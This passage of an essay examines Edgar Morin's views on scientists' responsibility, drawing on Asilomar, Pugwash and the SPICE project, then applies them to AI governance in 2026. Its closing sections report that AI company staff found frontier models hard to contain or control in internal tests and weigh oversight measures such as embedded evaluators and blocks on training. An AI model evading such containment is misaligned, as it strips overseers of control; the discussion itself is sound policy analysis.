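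The case of the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui shows how these aims can conflict. In 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had a small team, a passion for the project and little regard for the consensus in his field. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. The obvious solution is to protect deviant ideas and control dangerous acts. Morin does not draw this distinction in "Pour la science", and it is harder for him to draw than for most people because he holds that experimenting is already manipulation. The distinction still works in many cases. A committee can pay someone to develop an unpopular theory of heredity and forbid him to try it on embryos. But this requires someone with the authority to forbid experiments, and Morin doesn't say who that should be.

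Morin would probably reply that no arrangement is perfect. He says this about research committees on page 32, where he also calls the antagonism between professors and unions healthy. This answer is reasonable for recruitment, where a bad appointment wastes a salary, but it is less reassuring when a mistake could cause an epidemic.

Control by citizens is also problematic because it relies on the same people who, according to the neo-obscurantism hypothesis, have given up judging. Morin's most practical answer, in the 1988 paper, is to support bioethics committees whose members hold very different beliefs. He thinks that real ethical problems are conflicts between duties, since choosing good over evil takes only courage and will. So he wants the committees to bring these conflicts into the open rather than find a miraculous solution, and to accept compromises they know to be arbitrary, for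 instance on whether a human person exists from conception, at three months, at six months or at birth. He later chaired a CNRS committee called Sciences et citoyens. Committees like these can make a dispute public, but they give citizens little power over research budgets or weapons laboratories.

### Scientists who did reflect

Some scientists had been examining the effects of their work for decades before Morin's book was published. In 1957 twenty-two of them, from both sides of the Cold War, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project before the bomb was finished, helped organise the meeting and the long series of conferences that followed. The conferences gave Soviet and Western scientists a way to discuss arms control when official talks were difficult.

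The Pugwash conferences show that some scientists do reflect on their work, but scientific method may still give them no means of doing so. The participants knew about warheads from physics but had to learn about diplomacy elsewhere.

The Asilomar conference is harder to reconcile with Morin's argument. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked researchers to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. To test one of the fears, American government scientists later put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. They found the DNA far less infectious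 in this form than the virus itself. Biologists had therefore questioned their own research before any known accident, and had partly answered their questions by experiment.

Asilomar's organisers also left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and most of the participants were scientists with an interest in resuming their research. They discussed whether an organism might escape, but gave much less attention to who would own and sell what they made. Genentech, a company built on the new technique, opened the year after the conference. Asilomar therefore supports a narrower version of Morin's charge, that scientists examine the hazards of their work more readily than the economic and political interests around it.

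France had its own organisation, the Mouvement universel de la responsabilité scientifique, founded in the mid-1970s. Its journal published Besnier's essay. The organisation's existence shows that French scientists were discussing responsibility when Morin gave his Swiss lecture, but not how many of them changed their laboratory work.

Morin mentions none of these initiatives in "Pour la science" or in his two chapters on responsibility. In the 1986 talk, he concedes that scientific activity involves "beaucoup de réflexivité", and he praises Einstein, Bohr, Heisenberg and others as "wild philosophers" (p. 57). Yet in the preface of January 1990 he writes that scientific thought is incapable of thinking about itself. The two statements are consistent only if he means different kinds of reflection, such as thinking deeply about what an observation is, as Bohr did, and asking who pays for the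 instruments.

Later French writers describe a changed situation. In *La recherche éthique et les sciences*, Sinaceur (1995) says ethical reflection now appears to be an intrinsic part of research, and asks what constraints it places on scientists. *Science, philosophie et éthique* likewise considers it beyond doubt that there is an ethical movement in the sciences, but asks why it came so late. One plausible answer is that nothing in scientists' ordinary training required ethical reflection, so it had depended on worried individuals and sudden alarms.

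### Gosselin and the worship of reason

The French sociologist Gabriel Gosselin suggests another explanation in *La ciencia según Edgar Morin y la desacralización de la razón* (2022), which first appeared in French in 1987. The article concerns what Morin calls closed reason, a way of thinking in which people mistake their own system for reality and reject whatever does not fit. Morin wants to open it, while Gosselin prefers to say that people have made reason sacred and that it needs to be desacralised. He insists that this is more than a change of word, and he is right, because someone can invent a method for examining science if scientists merely lack one, but scientists who revere science may not want to use it.

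Gosselin also argues that attacking the reverence is not enough, because people then transfer it to something else. Rationalists drove out the old sacred things and ended up treating science as a theology. So he wants to reconnect science with what lies outside it by asking it an ethical question: what is your power? This is more definite than much of what Morin proposes, since a laboratory can list its funders, its patents and the users of its results. But Gosselin does not say who should ask the question or who should answer it. His evidence for the reverence comes largely from philosophers and from the cult of Reason during the French Revolution, so we can learn little from it about how working chemists feel.

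Gosselin does not find Morin entirely free of reverence either. He objects to a 1965 passage, quoted on page 15 of the 1982 edition, in which Morin hopes for a new scientism close to the religious aspiration. Gosselin finds this too ambiguous to keep. The passage was probably in the foreword of early quotations that Morin dropped in 1990.

Morin does not reply to Gosselin in the 1990 preface or in the Milan paper, which he gave a year after Gosselin's article. In that paper he even says that ethics needs a "religious" definition, meaning respect for the rights of human beings, of life and of nature, without any revealed religion. Gosselin's translator, José Luis Solana Ruiz, notes that Morin returned to the subject in *Éthique* (2004), the last volume of *La Méthode*. There Morin argues that scientists become ethically blind when they consider their work apart from the companies and states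 that finance it. Solana Ruiz connects this argument directly with the ethical question Gosselin had wanted to ask of science seventeen years earlier.

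## Reception, and the bearing on responsible AI research

Gosselin, who quoted the first edition of *Science avec conscience* by page in 1987, is one of the few early critics of the book who are easy to trace. Reviews from 1982 and 1983 are hard to find, though there may well have been some, since libraries have put only part of the French press of those years online. Morin's papers at IMEC, a French archive, would be a sensible place to look, because Delorme (2018) cites them for a 1973 magazine review of an earlier book. For now, the best evidence of the book's reception is how French sociologists treated Morin and what critics said about his larger project.

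### Marginal in sociology, famous elsewhere

Morin wrote in 1990 that being marginal had hurt him, and he had explained part of the reason in the discussion after his 1986 talk (pp. 82–85). In the 1960s a state research agency sent geographers, historians, doctors and others to study Plozévet, a commune in Brittany. Morin accepted a small grant to study modernisation there, intending to pass the money on to a young researcher. But the place fascinated him, and he stayed for a year, studying quarrels between generations, the situation of women and the regrouping of farmland, none of which was in the programme. His book on the commune annoyed the professors who had never left Paris and the young researchers who worked for them. The agency considered formally reprimanding him, and he threatened to ask what everyone else had done with the money. After May 1968, the sociologists turned to other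 disputes.

This is only Morin's account, and he tells it for laughs. By the time of the talk he had become a research director through seniority, a system he complains about elsewhere, and he called himself "un meuble", a piece of the institution's furniture. He was hardly marginal in France, since he drew a CNRS salary for decades and could publish a four-part essay in Le Monde, but he was marginal in his own discipline, and a younger witness supports him on that point.

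Foyer (2011), in *Libérer et écologiser les sciences sociales*, reports that French colleagues were nearly always surprised when he named Morin as an inspiration. Some barely knew the work, some dismissed it by reflex, and others admired it but found it too obscure to use. Foyer first heard of Morin after five years of higher education, by reading a Mexican anthropologist. In a 2007 interview with Foyer, Morin described his followers in French sociology as "très disséminés et très marginaux" (very scattered and very marginal).

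Foyer wrote a shorter version of his article for issue 60 of the journal Hermès (2011), which was devoted to Morin and had fifty contributors. Wolton's (2011) introduction says that Morin fascinates some people and irritates others, probably for the same reason, which is that he cheerfully crosses the borders between disciplines. Wolton says there is no "École Morin" because a school would be incompatible with Morin's philosophy. To those who call Morin a dabbler, he answers that many of them could not do what Morin does, and that overspecialised thinking also does damage. The second answer is fair, but the first is weak, because a biologist can spot a mistake about biology without being able to write six volumes spanning many disciplines.

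Wolton says he wants to avoid hagiography, but the issue celebrated Morin's ninetieth birthday, Morin chaired the scientific council of the institute where Wolton worked, and the introduction includes the words "Merci Edgar". The issue is good evidence of what Morin's admirers valued in him, but weaker evidence that he was right.

Any public neglect of Morin had ended by the time of his death. Boursorama called him a major figure in French intellectual life and reported many tributes. *Edgar Morin*, a page by the French national library (BnF), even says that he began developing "complex thought" in *Science avec conscience* in 1982. Morin would have objected to the date, because he had published the first volume of *La Méthode* in 1977 and insisted that most of his ideas on complexity were older still.

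### Readers in Brazil and the Spanish-speaking world

Wolton and Foyer agree that Latin Americans have recognised Morin more readily than the French have. Foyer guesses that Latin Americans have a cultural affinity for ideas that mix traditions. Translation must have helped too. The Barcelona publisher Anthropos brought out *Ciencia con consciencia* in 1984, so its translator must have worked from the first edition, while the Brazilian translation follows the revised one. Mexicans and Brazilians who cite the book may therefore have read different chapters.

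The response to Morin's death showed how wide this readership had become. *Adeus a Edgar Morin* (Marcelo, 2026) introduced readers of a Brazilian newspaper to his ideas on May 1968, globalisation and education. *Edgar Morin* (Gómez-Olano and Correa, 2026) explained his thought in ten points for a Spanish philosophy magazine, and *Un hombre fuera de lugar* (GDA, 2026) first ran in the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio. A Peruvian journal published a tribute issue, with the editorial *Todavía cantamos, todavía pensamos* and an article on complex thought in forensic social work. These publications show that Morin was famous, but not how many people have read his essays on science.

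The Argentine anthropologist Carlos Reynoso objected in *Modelos o metáforas* (2009) that Morin offers metaphors where scientists who study complexity build models. Morin restated what he meant by method and complexity in a later Spanish text. According to its abstract, recent critics had attributed to him claims he never made. Reynoso's objection matters a great deal to anyone who wants to predict how an ecosystem will behave, but less to someone like Foyer, who used Morin to study the dispute over genetically modified maize in Mexico. Foyer found that a biotechnologist saw a plant with a transferred gene, a seed company saw a product, a lawyer saw something to regulate, and an indigenous farmer saw an offence against a sacred being. They thought they were arguing about one problem, and Foyer didn't need equations to discover that they were arguing about several. Foyer admits that this approach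 takes much more time.

### Gagné's objection

The Quebec sociologist Gilles Gagné (1983) was harsher. His *Une science synthétique du réel* attacks the first volume of *La Méthode* rather than *Science avec conscience*, but much of what he says applies to both. Morin had written that merely refuting the old foundation of knowledge was hopeless, and that only a new foundation could ruin it. Gagné replies that "ce qui n'est pas réfuté ne peut pas être ruiné" (what is not refuted cannot be ruined). To refute a view, one has to state it in a way its defenders recognise, and risk discovering that it has merits. Morin's excuse for skipping this was that errors grow from principles people are not conscious of. Gagné rejects this excuse because the purpose of arguing with people is to make them conscious of such principles.

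Gagné's complaint fits "Pour la science" well. In four short paragraphs on page 28, Morin says that classical science excluded chance from its explanations, overlooked organisation, treated every contradiction as a mistake and left out the observer. He names no scientist who did all four. In the 1986 talk, however, he follows Karl Popper in holding that science advances when scientists refute one another. By then he was praising the practice Gagné had accused him of avoiding, even if he did not always follow it.

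Gagné also thinks Morin misunderstands why people want a view of the world. Morin wants to reconnect the scattered sciences so that people can have such a view again. Gagné replies that people who read photo-romances on the metro already have one, as do people who have been in love or looked for a job. He calls it anti-democratic to make a view of the world depend on assembling the sciences. This objection undermines Morin's fear of a new obscurantism and his remark that astronomers destroyed our comfortable universe and left us looking for a replacement on television (p. 86).

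The objection has a limit, though, because a person may have a rich and settled view of life and still be unable to tell whether a reactor is safe. She can take part in decisions about it without a synthesis of all knowledge, but only if someone explains the relevant parts to her first.

Gagné mocks Morin's vocabulary. In his parody, Morin meets some people who call a cat a dog and others who call a dog a cat, and settles the matter by joining the two words with arrows. This turns two usages that were each clear locally into an "imperial" confusion. Morin's loop from science to technology, society and the state is open to the same criticism unless someone traces each arrow in a particular case. Gosselin, in *The Return of the Subject and the ethics of Complexity*, is friendlier, but he also questions how far Morin stretches words such as "nature", "life" and *conscience*. If *conscience*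 is everywhere in nature, the word is less useful for saying who must answer for a decision.

### What Morin said about AI

Morin's early remarks on AI come from the 1986 talk, so they appear in the 1990 edition but not in the 1982 book. On pages 48 and 49 he uses AI to argue against narrow specialists. He says that expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, have made the idea of a General Problem Solver central. A general ability to solve problems needs reliable specialised information before it can solve any particular problem, and he infers that good specialists first need a broad competence.

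Morin has the history nearly backwards. The General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s, could solve puzzles and logic problems but little else. The designers of expert systems turned to detailed specialist knowledge because general methods had disappointed them. His conclusion fits today's language models better, since developers train them on a very wide range of text before adapting them to particular tasks.

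On pages 85 and 86, Morin discusses what motivates researchers. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had distinguished kinds of science by the interests behind them, such as controlling nature or freeing people through reflection. Morin thinks real researchers mix these interests, and he uses AI as his example. The AI researchers he has met want efficient programs, but they also want to find out what intelligence is. They also take it as a challenge when people tell them that machines do not think, and set out to build machines that think better than those people. Morin calls their interest "fondamentalement spéculatif". He adds that some of them are deluded in hoping to explain the brain, which is not organised like a computer, although the comparison may still teach us something.

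Morin obviously likes the AI researchers he describes, and he does not ask who funds them, though he could have. Japan had launched its government-funded Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, and the US Defense Department had begun a large programme of AI research for military uses in 1983. This funding does not disprove what he says about the researchers' curiosity, because a ministry would want to hire curious people. But curiosity does not protect against harm either. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about its use only after they have succeeded. He was describing the ethics of knowledge, and Morin's account of AI researchers would have been better if he had connected that ethics to their curiosity.

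His later remarks on computers are darker. In *Polycrises and the quest for a 'new way'*, an interview with Politique Internationale, he warns of a "neo-totalitarianism" based on computer control of everyone through smartphones, e-mail and facial recognition. This extends the fear of computer files in his chapter on technology to newer tools. *Le progrès des connaissances a suscité une régression de la pensée* (Morin, 2024) returned to another old theme, as its title indicates, that the progress of knowledge has caused thought to regress. In a magazine article that October, Morin (2024) again complained that knowledge multiplies in separate compartments and that material progress has brought no moral progress. These remarks show how little his diagnosis had changed in forty years, but we cannot tell from them what he thought of chatbots or of the companies that make them.

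### Responsible research and innovation

Morin wanted scientists to reflect on their work but gave them no procedure for it. In the 2010s, research funders tried to supply one under the name "responsible research and innovation". Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out the best-known version in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They ask researchers to anticipate what their work might lead to, examine their own aims and assumptions, include the public, and change course in response to what they learn.

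The test case was SPICE, a British project studying whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. Its engineers wanted to use a balloon to raise a hose one kilometre and spray water from it. The funders required a review panel to approve the experiment first. The panel agreed that it was safe and legal, but thought the team had not sufficiently considered later uses of the technique or what the public thought of it. The funders postponed the trial in 2011. The team cancelled it the following year, partly because of concerns about a patent application related to the technology.

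The water would have harmed nobody, but the panel was asking about the purpose of the research and who stood to gain from it. Asilomar's organisers had mostly left these questions alone, and Morin thought scientists could not see them. His book is unlikely to have inspired the framework, which grew out of British and American work on technology assessment and the sociology of science. Morin hopes above all for a reform of thought in the scientist's own mind, while Stilgoe and colleagues treat reflexivity as a public duty of institutions, including funders. Their version is more practical, because a panel can delay an experiment even if the scientist running it has not changed how they think.

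The approach has since lost some prominence. The European Union made it a theme of its 2014–2020 research programme but gave it no programme of its own in the next one, although British funders still recommend a version of it. It also has a weakness that matters for AI. The panel could stop SPICE because the project depended on public money, but a company that funds its own research faces no such review unless it sets one up or the law requires one.

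### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Morin had died two months earlier, so applying his argument to the letter or the events that followed it is extrapolation.

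The letter comes close to what Morin wanted in 1982, when he urged researchers to speak up as researchers, although not every employee of an AI company does research. Its signatories, who were neither company heads nor union delegates negotiating over pay, had thought about where their work was leading and who would have to act. This counts against Morin's claim that nobody is worse equipped than scientists to think about their own science.

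Morin's claim that scientists lack power holds up better. An engineer can refuse a task or resign, but her employer can replace her, and a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't. This would explain why people who build the systems turned to a government. They are not as helpless as Morin's scientists, however, since a company that lost much of its skilled staff at once would be in trouble. But signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many would resign.

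In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. The article doesn't say how many employees were worried, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But those who keep building models they doubt are safe are in the position Morin described when he said that every scientist serves two gods.

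Morin expected the discovery of this conflict to put scientists into a crisis, which he considered a condition of moral progress. He was less clear about what they should do next. According to Axios, the staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This might protect the public from a dangerous product, but it would also leave a very powerful one with a few people whom nobody outside could watch. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The case illustrates what Morin called the ecology of action, since a cautious decision could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

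It also recalls page 54, where Morin says that totalitarian states had learned to give their physicists and geneticists "oases" in which they could argue freely, provided the habit did not spread to the rest of society. An AI company in the United States is nothing like a totalitarian state, and its employees can talk to news outlets such as Axios. But a company could allow plenty of free debate inside its laboratory while the public has very little control over it.

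### Who controls the companies?

Morin is less reliable on who holds the power. He mentions economic interests, but on page 35 he identifies the "pouvoirs-maîtres", the powers that control science, with nation-states, and on page 54 he says that states benefit most from great discoveries. In 2026 private companies owned the strongest AI models, and governments were trying to catch up. Morin also describes scientists as producing crumbs of power that other people gather. That description does not fit Dario Amodei, who trained as a physicist and runs the AI company Anthropic.

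In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei even asked for more state control. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

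Morin's loop partly supports Sacks, because it suggests that companies will try to steer the governments that regulate them. But that suspicion doesn't show whether the rules are good. A waiting period for the most advanced developers would make little sense as a way to keep out small competitors, although a large company might still gain if its own methods became the official tests.

Congress had passed none of this by early December. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in ways that bear on Morin's argument:

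| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions of their models that affect third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

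If Morin is right that the power to manipulate begins in the experiment, release is a late point to start checking. A rule that covers only release would not apply to a model that a company kept for its own use, the option the staff were debating. Evaluators inside the company could see such a model, and a power to block training could stop it from being made. On this point, Morin's argument supports the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan over a release-only rule, although most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

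The liability clause is relevant to Morin's fear of a general irresponsibility because a court can make a company pay for damage without a scientific concept of responsibility or a single engineer to blame. Liability would give the company's managers a reason to listen to employees who raise concerns of conscience, though it would not make anyone more conscientious.

Citizens would still depend on officials and evaluators to understand what the companies were doing, so Morin's demand that citizens control the state that controls them would still apply. So would his observation that no authority stands above nation-states. Congress could block a training run in California but not one in China, which is presumably why the employees had asked for an international effort.
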